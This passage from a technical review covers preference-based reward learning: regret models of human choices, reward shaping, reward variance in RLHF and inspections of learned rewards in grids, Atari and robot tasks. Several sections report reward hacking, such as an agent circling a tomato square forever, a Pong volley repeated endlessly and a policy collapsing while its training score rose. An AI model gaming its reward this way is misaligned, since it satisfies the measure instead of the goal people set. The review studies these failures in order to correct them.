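Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grids. The best policy ends the episode in 60 of them and continues forever in the other 30. They varied the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the choices contained errors, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action with one that maximized the total score. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, whether the highest-scoring loop gained or lost points correctly predicted which agent did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

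The paper's remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode ends. The agent then stays in an "absorbing state", where nothing more happens and every step scores 0 by definition. In the corridor, one such clip might show the agent stepping from cell 4 to the goal and staying there for a step. This clip and the clip from cell 1 to cell 3 both have zero regret, so people who judge by regret will split evenly between them. The function with the added constant gives them 1.1 and 2.2 points, which predicts that 75% of people will prefer the clip from cell 1 to cell 3. Because the constant now causes wrong predictions, training can correct it.

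In 30 random grids, adding such clips moved the highest score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way, so agents may still be biased toward ending an episode or avoiding its end. The remedy also assumes that people place no value on time after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues (2022) doubted that this is always true. Someone might value an early finish because it frees the agent for other work.

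A stronger fix is to subtract the highest score in each state from every score in that state. In the 90 small grids, this made the two kinds of agent perform identically. But Knox and colleagues advise against it because it is safe only if people judged by regret. If they judged by partial return and the fit correctly learned -1 for every step in the corridor, the subtraction would turn every score into 0 and remove the incentive to reach the goal.

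### A different reading of language-model training

Developers usually train a chatbot as if each answer were a whole episode, even though an answer affects what the user writes next. Knox and colleagues point out that if the scores are rewards, this method effectively sets the discount factor to 0, ignoring all later turns. They found no justification for this in the work behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Developers can't infer a discount factor from the comparisons, because each covers only one step and discounting affects only later steps.

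The training code is the same whether or not raters judge by regret, but the method makes sense if they do. An answer's score is then its advantage, which already reflects how the answer affects the rest of the conversation. For instance, asking a user to clarify a vague request delivers nothing immediately but may lead to a much better outcome, and a rater who judges by regret would credit it for that. Choosing the highest-scoring answer at each turn would then be the best policy for the whole conversation, whatever the discount factor.

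The reading also suggests a risk in summing the scores over a conversation. A positive constant added to every score could then reward the chatbot for prolonging the conversation, much as the agent was rewarded for circling in the corridor. The constant does no harm when the chatbot is trained on one answer at a time.

Knox and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, and their experiments all use grids. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that the accounts make much the same predictions when there is only one step, so data from single answers can't easily confirm it. The predictions could differ more when raters judge the separate steps of a longer solution. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that regret is the better basis for such feedback and adapts it to training with a KL penalty. The score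 of a step is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the best policy and its probability under the starting model.

### Objections and later tests

The regret model requires people to know how good the best available behaviour would be. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a person may not know the best policy, and without knowing it cannot meaningfully estimate how far a clip falls short. In their account, a person adds the reward within a clip to a rough estimate of how well the agent they are watching will do afterwards. Like regret, this favours a clip that approaches the goal, but it does not require knowing the best policy. Their experiments test a training method based on this account, but do not test how well the account predicts people's choices.

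*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticises regret-based methods for often treating every clip as if the best policy had produced it. When a weak agent does badly, the learner may then attribute the result to chance in the environment. The paper proposes recording which policy produced each clip and taking that policy's weaknesses into account.

A more basic problem arises when people are wrong about the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. This person prefers a clip in which the robot heads for the left edge. If the learning algorithm uses the real layout and assumes that the person judges clips by regret, it can explain the choice only by assigning a large reward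 to the left edge, which the person saw merely as a shortcut to the treasure.

Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which scores a clip by

partial return + V(last state)

V is the person's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong, and the learner fits it together with the reward. V captures the false belief about the edge, so the reward still describes the wish to reach the treasure. A chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent loses the queen, but only because this makes winning more likely. The learned reward should be for winning, and V should account for the queen's importance.

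Marklund and Van Roy proved that if a reward and V together explain all of a person's choices between clips, the reward ranks long-run outcomes as the person does. The proof assumes that the person imagines how each clip would continue and prefers the one with the better continuation, and that no clip permanently affects the imagined future. The learner also needs some pairs whose clips start in different states. Otherwise, a potential can move from V into the reward without changing any prediction, and the learned reward can again contain shaping.

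The approach also works if people actually judge by partial return, since V can then be zero everywhere. It works for choices based on regret too, if the person and the learner both have correct beliefs about the environment. A plain partial-return fit is less robust because, if people choose by bootstrapped return, it generally mixes their expectations into the reward.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by a team that overlaps with Knox and colleagues, reports further tests of how people judge. Most of these tests used the delivery game, and participants again learned the true reward first. Without special instructions, they still tended to judge by regret. In a new spaceship game, people trained to use partial return followed it less closely than untrained people followed regret.

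But people's judgments can change with what they are shown and how the question is worded. When participants in groups of 39 to 43 saw each clip's partial return or its regret, their choices moved significantly toward whichever measure was shown, even though nobody told them to use it. The wording of the question had smaller effects, in groups of nine. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly toward regret, but the change was not statistically significant.

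In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. When the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", the participants' choices moved significantly toward regret, which measures the quality of a decision regardless of luck. The researchers had expected them to give more weight to where the van ended up.

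## Training experiments in which a learned reward teaches better than the true one

An agent that gets credit for progress should learn faster than one that earns nothing until it reaches the goal. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on simulated robots and video games in which some agents did better with a learned reward than with the true one. They suggested that human feedback can give a "better-shaped" reward. Researchers later found a similar advantage with language models, but it had a different cause.

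### Robots and video games

The robot experiments covered eight simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged "Ant" walk. The true rewards were simple formulas, at most quadratic in distances, positions and velocities. Some agents learned directly from the true reward. Others learned only from a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips. These comparisons came either from people or from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. All agents were scored on the true reward.

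People made 700 comparisons for each task, and the program made 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 comparisons, the learned rewards nearly matched the true reward on all the tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents trained on the learned rewards did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested this may be because the fitting procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward.

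That result involved no human judgment. The program compared clips only by the true reward inside each one, so the regret account of human preferences cannot explain the gain. The use of clips might explain it. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps, and a comparison constrains only the clip's total reward, so a network can assign reward to the steps that lead up to a rewarded step as well as to that step. The training settings are another possible cause. Agents with a learned reward also received a small bonus for varied behaviour, to help them adapt as the reward changed, and this may have helped them explore. The paper mentions the bonus only for learned rewards.

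Human comparisons were usually 50 to 100 percent as efficient as the program's, but on the Ant task they did significantly better than the program's. The instructions for that task told raters to judge first by upright posture and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The researchers had written the useful hint into the instructions, so the result shows that raters can pass on a hint but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

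The driving game Enduro is better evidence that people add shaping of their own. The player scores by passing other cars, and an agent that steers at random seldom passes any, so agents learned poorly from the true reward and from the program's comparisons. An agent trained on human comparisons did better, and Christiano and colleagues report that raters tended to reward any progress toward passing a car. The raters did this without being asked, since their instructions were to favour passing cars over being passed and to judge only what they saw in the clip. However, another learning algorithm, DQN, achieved comparable results with the true reward.

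In most of the other six Atari games, the learned reward had no such advantage. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on the program's comparisons never caught up with those trained on the true reward, and in Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level.

The results for human feedback, including those for Ant and Enduro, each come from a single run, while the other results average five runs for robots and three for games. The researchers inferred that the learned rewards were better shaped from the agents' performance alone, without examining the rewards themselves.

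Another of their experiments shows how narrow a learned reward can be. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from clips of an untrained agent. It needed new comparisons to stay useful as the agent's behaviour changed.

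### How a hint shortens the search

An agent that rarely encounters a reward has little to learn from, so it has to explore. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analysed how much less such an agent has to explore when it is given a rough estimate of each state's value under the best policy. The estimate never exceeds the true value, and the true value is at most β times the estimate.

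Like many exploration methods, the algorithm gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has seldom tried, but it makes the bonus smaller where the hint is low. It also caps the agent's estimate of each state's value at β times the hint.

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, and reaching a goal four steps away gives a reward of 1 for each step left on arrival. An agent that goes straight there collects 6. After one step in the wrong direction, it has nine steps left and is five steps from the goal, so it can collect at most 4. If β is 1.2, the cap for that state is no higher than 4.8, which is below 6, so the agent can soon rule out the wrong turn and every state beyond it. If β is 1.9, the cap may be as high as 7.6, and the agent may have to explore further.

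Gupta and colleagues proved that the amount of experience needed to learn then depends mainly on the number of states the hint cannot rule out, rather than the total number of states. In their simulations, the hint helped a lot when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end. It helped much less when the agent and the goal were at opposite ends, because the agent could only explore toward the goal. Poor hints did little harm on an open grid until they became very inaccurate, but they slowed learning considerably in corridors, which have few routes to the goal.

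This explains why progress rewards could matter in Enduro, but a learned reward does not always provide useful guidance. *SLOPE* (2026) plotted the rewards that TD-MPC2, a control algorithm, predicted in tasks with sparse rewards. The predictions were almost flat across states with a true reward of zero. A reward model that used potential shaping separated these states more clearly. The experiment did not involve human comparisons, but it shows that fitting a network to a sparse reward does not by itself produce a well-shaped reward.

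### Why similar scores slow training

A language model usually receives one score for a whole answer, so the reward cannot be spread over steps. Razin and colleagues showed that a model can still learn faster from a learned reward than from the true one if the learned reward separates likely answers more clearly. Reward variance measures this separation. It is the average squared distance of an answer's score from the mean, which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the current policy. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs put in the right order, so it does not depend on the size of these gaps.

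The usual training methods, called policy gradient methods, make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable weight, which changes at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score - mean score)

If all the likely answers score close to the mean, these rates are all small. An answer the policy almost never writes may score far from the mean, but its low probability keeps its rate small too. Changing the weights then barely changes the average score, and the training objective is called flat.

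A flat start would matter less if the objective soon became steeper. Razin and colleagues proved that it cannot do so quickly, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(-1/3)

Here the variance is an average over the training prompts under the starting policy. The bound applies to both the true reward and the score used in training. The constant depends on the size of the increase, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. That sensitivity could in theory grow during training and compensate for low variance, but the experiments showed no sign of this.

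For example, suppose two reward models score three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability at the start | Score from the first model | Score from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | Almost 50% | 0.9 | -0.9 |
| C | Almost 0 | -1.0 | -1.0 |

Both reward models rank the answers in the same order. With the first, A and B each lie 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0025. With the second, they each lie 0.95 from the mean, so the variance is 0.9025, or 361 times as large. The cube root of 361 is about 7, so the minimum training time is about 7 times as long with the first model. The actual difference can be larger. If each answer has its own weight and there is no KL penalty, training takes 19 times as long with the first model, because its gap between A and B is one-nineteenth as large.

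Multiplying the first model's scores by 19 would remove the difference in this example. But in practice, a trainer has to estimate the effect of each change from a sample of answers. When the objective is nearly flat, the noise in that estimate can be larger than the effect, and multiplying the scores increases the noise too. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, rescaling did not change the pattern of results.

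They also proved that, for any starting policy, some reward model with perfect accuracy trains it arbitrarily slowly, while another trains it quickly despite ranking almost every pair of answers wrongly. The second model gives one good answer a much higher score than the others, and its speed depends on how often the starting policy writes that answer. Accuracy is still valuable because an inaccurate reward model is usually more prone to reward hacking. Only accuracy matters in best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the highest-scoring one.

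### Experiments with language models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could calculate, so they used the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human judgment. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with ranked answers.

The experiment used five reward models trained on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The models differed in how many of these pairs came from the policy's own answers instead of UltraFeedback. A sixth reward was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept the answers in the same order but made their scores nearly equal. The table shows three of the five learned rewards, along with the flattened reward and the true reward.

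| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

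Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate learned rewards did. In the first couple of the six training epochs, training on a learned reward even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This lead disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

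Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the first epoch's increase in the score used for training, and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy, averaged over both kinds of answers, had a correlation of -0.40 with the increase in the true reward, partly because one of the six was chosen to be perfectly accurate but flat. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted the increase in the true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

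Variance alone predicted the increase in the true reward less well when the researchers changed the set-up:

| Set-up | Correlation for variance | Correlation for variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, a different true reward | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first tuned on UltraFeedback answers | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Each correlation is based on only six reward models. In the last set-up, the five learned rewards had variances between 0.69 and 0.76, too close together to distinguish them well. The true reward's variance was only 0.32, and the learned rewards' early lead over it was larger than in the main experiment.

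The variances also depend on how the researchers scaled the rewards. They gave each reward a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The true reward's variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of its variation is between answers to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts. Comparisons don't determine the offset that a reward model adds to every answer to a prompt. If these offsets vary widely between prompts, the scaling shrinks the useful differences between answers to the same prompt. In another experiment with Pythia-1B, the researchers instead scaled each reward by its typical spread within a prompt. The original variances still had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase in the training score, but only 0.28 with the increase in the true reward.

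Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied with the language model. For Llama-3.2-1B, tuned on UltraFeedback answers, the best one had scored only 74.5 on the RewardBench benchmark, while two others had scored 88.4 and 90.9. High variance did not help if accuracy was poor. Training Pythia-2.8B with RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the highest variance, raised the score from that reward model by 0.58 but the true reward by only 0.09. Training it with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which was more accurate, raised the reward model's score by 0.29 and the true reward by 0.17. For some other language models, the differences in true reward were too small to separate the reward models clearly.

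### Later tests and limits

In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) raised the variance without training a new reward model. For each group of eight answers, their method moves the scores as far apart as it can while keeping the same average and staying within a fixed range. It may create ties but never reverses the order of two answers. If four equally likely answers score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores are 0, 0, 0.8 and 1, and the variance rises from 0.07 to 0.21. They tested the method on a Pythia model with two public reward models, repeating each training run four times. After the same number of steps, the adjusted scores had led to a higher true reward, again measured by ArmoRM, than the original scores.

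The experiment supports the idea that the spacing of scores matters, but it does not isolate the effect of variance. Yang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which standardises scores within each group and so cancels any difference in overall spread. The benefit must therefore come from the change in the relative gaps between scores. In the example, the two weakest answers now tie, and most of the difference in scores is between them and the two best.

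Other work confirms that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to the result of training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on picking the correct answer out of four. The scores predicted performance in best-of-N sampling well, as the theory would suggest. They predicted RLHF results less reliably, because those results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward model has to suit the policy, though a mismatch could do harm for reasons other than low variance.

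Fast growth in the training score can also be misleading. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The training score rose steadily both times. On tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B. A flat objective cannot explain the collapse, because RRM-32B gave the policy enough signal to raise its training score. The paper attributes such failures to reward hacking.

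Variance also does not show which answers the scores separate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, showed that a reward model can teach better than the true reward because it scores certain answers wrongly. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 2% of the time, a mediocre one 28% of the time and a poor one 70% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The mean reward is 0.188. By the formula for the simplest policy, the weight of the excellent answer grows at a rate of 0.02 × 0.812 ≈ 0.016, and that of the mediocre one at 0.28 × 0.412 ≈ 0.115. Training therefore favours the mediocre answer at first, even though the true reward ranks all three correctly.

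If a reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre answer 0, the mean falls to 0.02, and only the excellent answer becomes more likely. Shang and colleagues call such errors beneficial and proved that without them, training can stall near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. Other errors, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes, are usually harmless. The same reasoning applies to problems that a program can check, where partial credit may slow training if the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

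The proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact calculations of how each weight affects the average score. For practical use, Shang and colleagues also developed versions of accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

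### Spread over steps and spread over answers

In the robot, game and language-model experiments, a reward seems to teach well when it gives different scores to things the learner already does. An Enduro agent that rarely passes a car can still get closer to one, and a language model that rarely writes an excellent answer may still write some that are better than others. This also explains why a reward can stop being useful when the learner changes, as happened with the Pong agents.

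But the two kinds of spread can change independently. Shaping by distance separates good steps from bad ones in the corridor, but it raises the return of every complete walk from cell 1 by the same amount, so the variance of those returns doesn't change. Giving reward word by word through a potential would also leave the variance in reward between finished answers unchanged.

Unlike potential shaping, increasing the gap between two answers' rewards can change the best policy when training includes a KL penalty. In the example with three answers, with a penalty weight of 0.05, the value that Razin and colleagues used, the best policy writes answer A about 88% of the time under the first reward model and almost always under the second, although both models rank the answers identically.

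## Inspection of reward functions learned in small environments

Christiano and colleagues judged their learned rewards only by how well agents trained on them performed. Other researchers have since inspected learned rewards in small grids, video games and simulated vehicles, where they can compare the learned reward with the known true one. They found some shaping, but also a lot of noise and rules that match the true reward only by coincidence.

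### Probing a reward model

Michaud and colleagues studied neural networks that take images of an environment and output a reward. They used saliency maps, which show how much the reward would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and occlusion maps, which show how much it changes when one patch of the image is blurred. Occlusion maps suit video games, where a ball or a ship covers many pixels. Both maps show which parts of the image matter, but not what rule connects them to the reward. To test guesses about the rule, the researchers also made images by hand, including some that could never occur in the environment.

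They fitted these networks directly to true reward values, recorded while an expert agent acted, rather than to comparisons. This should be an easier way to learn a reward, and it means the errors they found are not due to vague or inconsistent human choices.

In their simplest environment, an agent moves through a small grid to a goal block, which appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. Computing it requires the image before the step, which shows where the goal is, and the image after the step, which shows whether the agent is on it. The saliency maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the step. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. The two rules always agree in this grid because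 the agent hides the only goal block by standing on it.

The hand-made images confirmed the guess. With the goal deleted, the network output about 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it output about 0 instead of 1, and with many goals it output a large negative number.

Policies trained on the wrong rule still did well, even when the researchers trained them in a new grid with a goal in both corners. The learned reward there was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal still scored highest. The policies earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. The rule would fail badly in a grid with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

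### Reading the score display

The Atari results were less reassuring. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball's position. In the submarine game Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates its display at the moment it gives a reward, so the network could predict the reward just by detecting a change in the pixels. Breakout updates its display one step later, so the display was useless for predicting the reward.

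When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout reward stayed the same and the Seaquest reward became much noisier. They also trained a policy in each version of each game:

| Game | Return with the true reward | Return with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

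Policies trained on the learned rewards earned between 35% and 58% of the return achieved with the true reward. The highest share came from Seaquest without its display, where the learned reward had lost its main input. Breakout's learned reward depended on a sensible feature but did no better than Seaquest's. The maps were therefore a poor guide to how well a policy would do. As Michaud and colleagues point out, these tools give equal weight to every change in output, although potential shaping and rescaling change the output a great deal without affecting the best policy.

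### Wrong rules learned from comparisons

Rewards fitted to comparisons can contain the same kind of mistake, with worse results. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to more than 52,000 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. A program made the comparisons using the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
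|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher totals than the successful ones, so the rewards caused the failures, not the training that followed. In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them, so it kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the person's head. In the reaching task, a saliency map showed that the reward rose with the speed of one of the arm's joints, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input.

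*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar failure in a grid where the agent should visit every square that has a tomato. In many of the 1,800 comparisons, the better clip visited more tomato squares. The agent trained on the resulting reward stayed on one tomato square forever.

### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

A learned reward may look complicated only because it contains shaping. To check this, Jenner and Gleave developed a method that searches for the most readable reward among all those that differ from the learned one by potential shaping.

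The search starts with some potential Φ and adds the shaping term, γΦ(s') - Φ(s), to the learned reward for each step. It then measures how complicated the result is, adjusts the potential to make the result simpler, and repeats. It never needs to know how the reward model works inside, only what it outputs. Jenner and Gleave tried two measures of complexity:

sparsity cost = average of f(reward for a step)

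smoothness cost = average of f(reward for a step - reward for the next step)

Here f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|), and the choice made little difference. A low sparsity cost means that most rewards are close to zero, and a low smoothness cost means that the reward changes little from one step to the next. Counting the non-zero rewards would measure sparsity more literally, but a count changes in jumps, so it could not guide the search toward small adjustments that help. A noisy reward would also have almost no exact zeros.

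The two costs can lead to different choices of reward, as the five-cell corridor shows. The true reward is -1 for all eight possible steps, so with f(x) = |x| its sparsity cost is 1. The reward shaped by distance is 0 for the four steps to the right, -2 for the three steps to the left and -1 for the step into the wall, so its sparsity cost is 7/8. Minimizing the sparsity cost would therefore select the shaped reward over the true one, whereas minimizing the smoothness cost would select the true reward, whose smoothness cost is 0 because it never changes. Jenner and Gleave suggest running the search with several costs and showing the user every result.

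The method worked well on shaping that the researchers had added by hand. They used two true rewards in a ten-by-ten grid, one for reaching a corner and one for following a diagonal path to it. They added to each reward a potential based on the distance to the goal, the same potential with its sign reversed, or random numbers. In every case, the method recovered a reward close to the original.

They then examined rewards learned in the same grids from comparisons a program had made using the true reward. These looked very noisy before and after the search. The search usually made the goal a little easier to see, but the rewards were still hard to understand. Rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations were even further from the true ones. Jenner and Gleave concluded that neither method had simply learned the true reward with complicated but valid shaping added.

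That conclusion is sound for these rewards, but the test is weak evidence about whether human feedback adds shaping. The program chose between clips using only the true reward, so its choices did not favour progress, and there was little reason to expect shaping in the result. The reward models also stored a separate number for every possible step, and nothing kept the numbers for neighbouring squares similar, which may have made the learned rewards noisier than a neural network's.

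A more recent experiment shows that a reward learned from comparisons can be clean. Drago and colleagues used a simulated judge in a five-by-five grid with two objectives, one of which was to reach a target square. The learned reward for that objective was positive only at the target and almost constant everywhere else. But their grid was a quarter of the size of Jenner and Gleave's, and they plotted one reward value per square, while Jenner and Gleave plotted one for every step.

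### A test with a judge that rewards progress

Jenner and Gleave also simulated people who reward progress. They used mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. One simulated person chose between clips using the true reward, and another used the true reward plus potential shaping, where the potential of each state was its value under the best policy. Each action in this task has only one possible outcome, so the second simulated person in effect judged clips by regret.

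Mountain car has infinitely many possible steps, so the researchers plotted the learned reward over time while an expert drove. The search made both learned rewards simpler and helped most with the one learned from the progress-based choices, as the regret account of human judgment predicts.

Both rewards were still noisy after the search. To check whether the search caused the noise, Jenner and Gleave ran it on hand-shaped versions of the true reward. It recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant, for two simple kinds of shaping and made the reward much simpler for a more complex kind. None of these results had similar noise, so the noise in the learned rewards is probably real error. The experiment supports the view that a reward learned from progress-based choices is the true reward plus shaping plus error. But no people took part, so it can't show how large each part is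 in rewards learned from real human feedback.

### Where the errors are

Errors in a learned reward matter most in places the agent seldom visited during training. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) plotted the reward learned in a small world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*). The agent that supplied the clips for comparison rarely left that room, so the comparisons hardly constrained the reward outside it. The network sometimes gave states outside the room more reward than any state inside.

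The original agent was unaffected, but the researchers also froze the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. Some did much better than the original agent, and almost as many did much worse, with a true return close to zero. When the researchers averaged five separately trained reward networks, every new agent in this world did at least as well as the original, because the networks made different errors in the unvisited room and the average had lower peaks.

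McKinney and colleagues found a related problem in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the original agent had more practice between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but new agents trained on the final reward performed worse. They think that nearly all the clips then showed good running, so the reward gave little guidance to a beginner. The reverse happened in Pong, where a reward learned from clips from the start of training was no use to a better player.

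*MAVRL* (2026), which covers rewards inferred from comparisons, ratings and demonstrations, maps both the estimated rewards and their uncertainty. The colour of each square shows the estimated reward, and the size of the square shows how certain the estimate is. This helps readers see which estimates the data support, which a map of the rewards alone would not show.

### Rewards in the form of decision trees

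A researcher can require the reward to have a simple form from the start, such as a decision tree, instead of simplifying a neural network afterwards. In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent is more than eight units from the left wall, lead to a "leaf" with a fixed reward. A person can read the whole rule if the tree is small.

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learned such trees from about 600 comparisons per task, or roughly an hour of a person's time. Their method first gives each episode a score that fits the comparisons. It then divides each score evenly over the steps of the episode, and a leaf's reward is the average of the shares that fall in it. The method grows the tree by adding the questions that best separate high shares from low ones,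 then removes questions that add too little.

In a maze with lava to avoid and food to reach, the reward function learned from a program's comparisons was a tree with nine leaves. The leaves followed the layout of the maze, with low reward in the lava and high reward around the food. The high-reward area extended slightly too far, and agents sometimes stopped just short of the food.

Bewley and Lecue also collected comparisons from 62 people, who did not know the true rewards. The trees worked well for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but not for the maze or for driving a car to a goal. In the maze, one leaf gave high reward to the whole upper third, so the agent had no reason to go on to the food. Most episodes that reached the upper third also reached the food, so dividing credit evenly did not distinguish between the two. Rewarding behaviour that usually comes before success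 may have helped the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues, but here it led the agent to stop short of the food.

In the driving task, the car started facing right, and in most successful episodes it drove straight ahead to a goal in front of it. The learned tree penalized leaving this central corridor. Some agents then drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind them.

None of the trees learned from people split on the agent's action, so their rewards depended only on the state. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalizing from this, but it fits the evidence from the delivery game that people care about where a clip ends up.

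### What a simple reward costs

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) measured how much performance drops when a tree is used instead of a neural network. A simulated aircraft had to follow another aircraft, chase it, or land with reference to it. For each task, the researchers learned rewards from 1,000 comparisons made by a program, using either a neural network or an improved kind of tree with about 20 leaves. The table gives medians of ten runs, where 0 means the agent did as well with the learned reward as with the true one, and 1 means it did no better than random.

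| Task | Loss with a neural network | Loss with a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | -0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The loss from using a tree was small, and it was largest for following, the task with the simplest true reward. That reward was a linear formula, which a neural network can fit easily but a tree can only approximate in steps of constant value. The other two true rewards had more terms and sudden jumps, which suit a tree better. Three tasks are weak evidence, as Bewley and colleagues acknowledge, but the result suggests that how simple a reward is depends partly on the form used to write it.

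Bewley and colleagues examined the best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves. It used all four features in the true reward and had correctly learned a heavy penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. It had not learned the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, because the shortest distance in any of its questions was 43.3. It also used features that the true reward did not, and penalized the aircraft for falling further behind. They suggest that this may have been useful shaping, because agents did slightly better with this tree than with the true reward, but they did not test this by removing the extra features.

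Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used decision trees that can be trained like a neural network. At each question, the tree assigns probabilities to going left and right instead of choosing one. The trained tree can output a "soft" reward, which is the average of all the leaves weighted by their probabilities. It can also output a "hard" reward, which comes from the most likely leaf alone and, unlike the soft reward, can be traced to a few decisions.

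In a ten-by-ten grid of handwritten digits, where the true reward was the digit's value, the hard reward led to 92.9% of the best possible return, the soft reward to 97.3% and a neural network to 97.7%. In Atari games the trees did worse than a neural network, and Kalra and Brown report that soft rewards did better than hard ones. They suggest that hard rewards may be too sparse, and see a tension between shaped rewards, which train agents well, and simple rewards, which people can read.

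The evidence for this from the games is weak. There were four comparisons of soft and hard rewards, covering two games and two ways of training the tree. The soft reward did better in three of the four when measured by the average of the middle half of the results, but in only two when measured by the ordinary average. Results also varied widely between runs.

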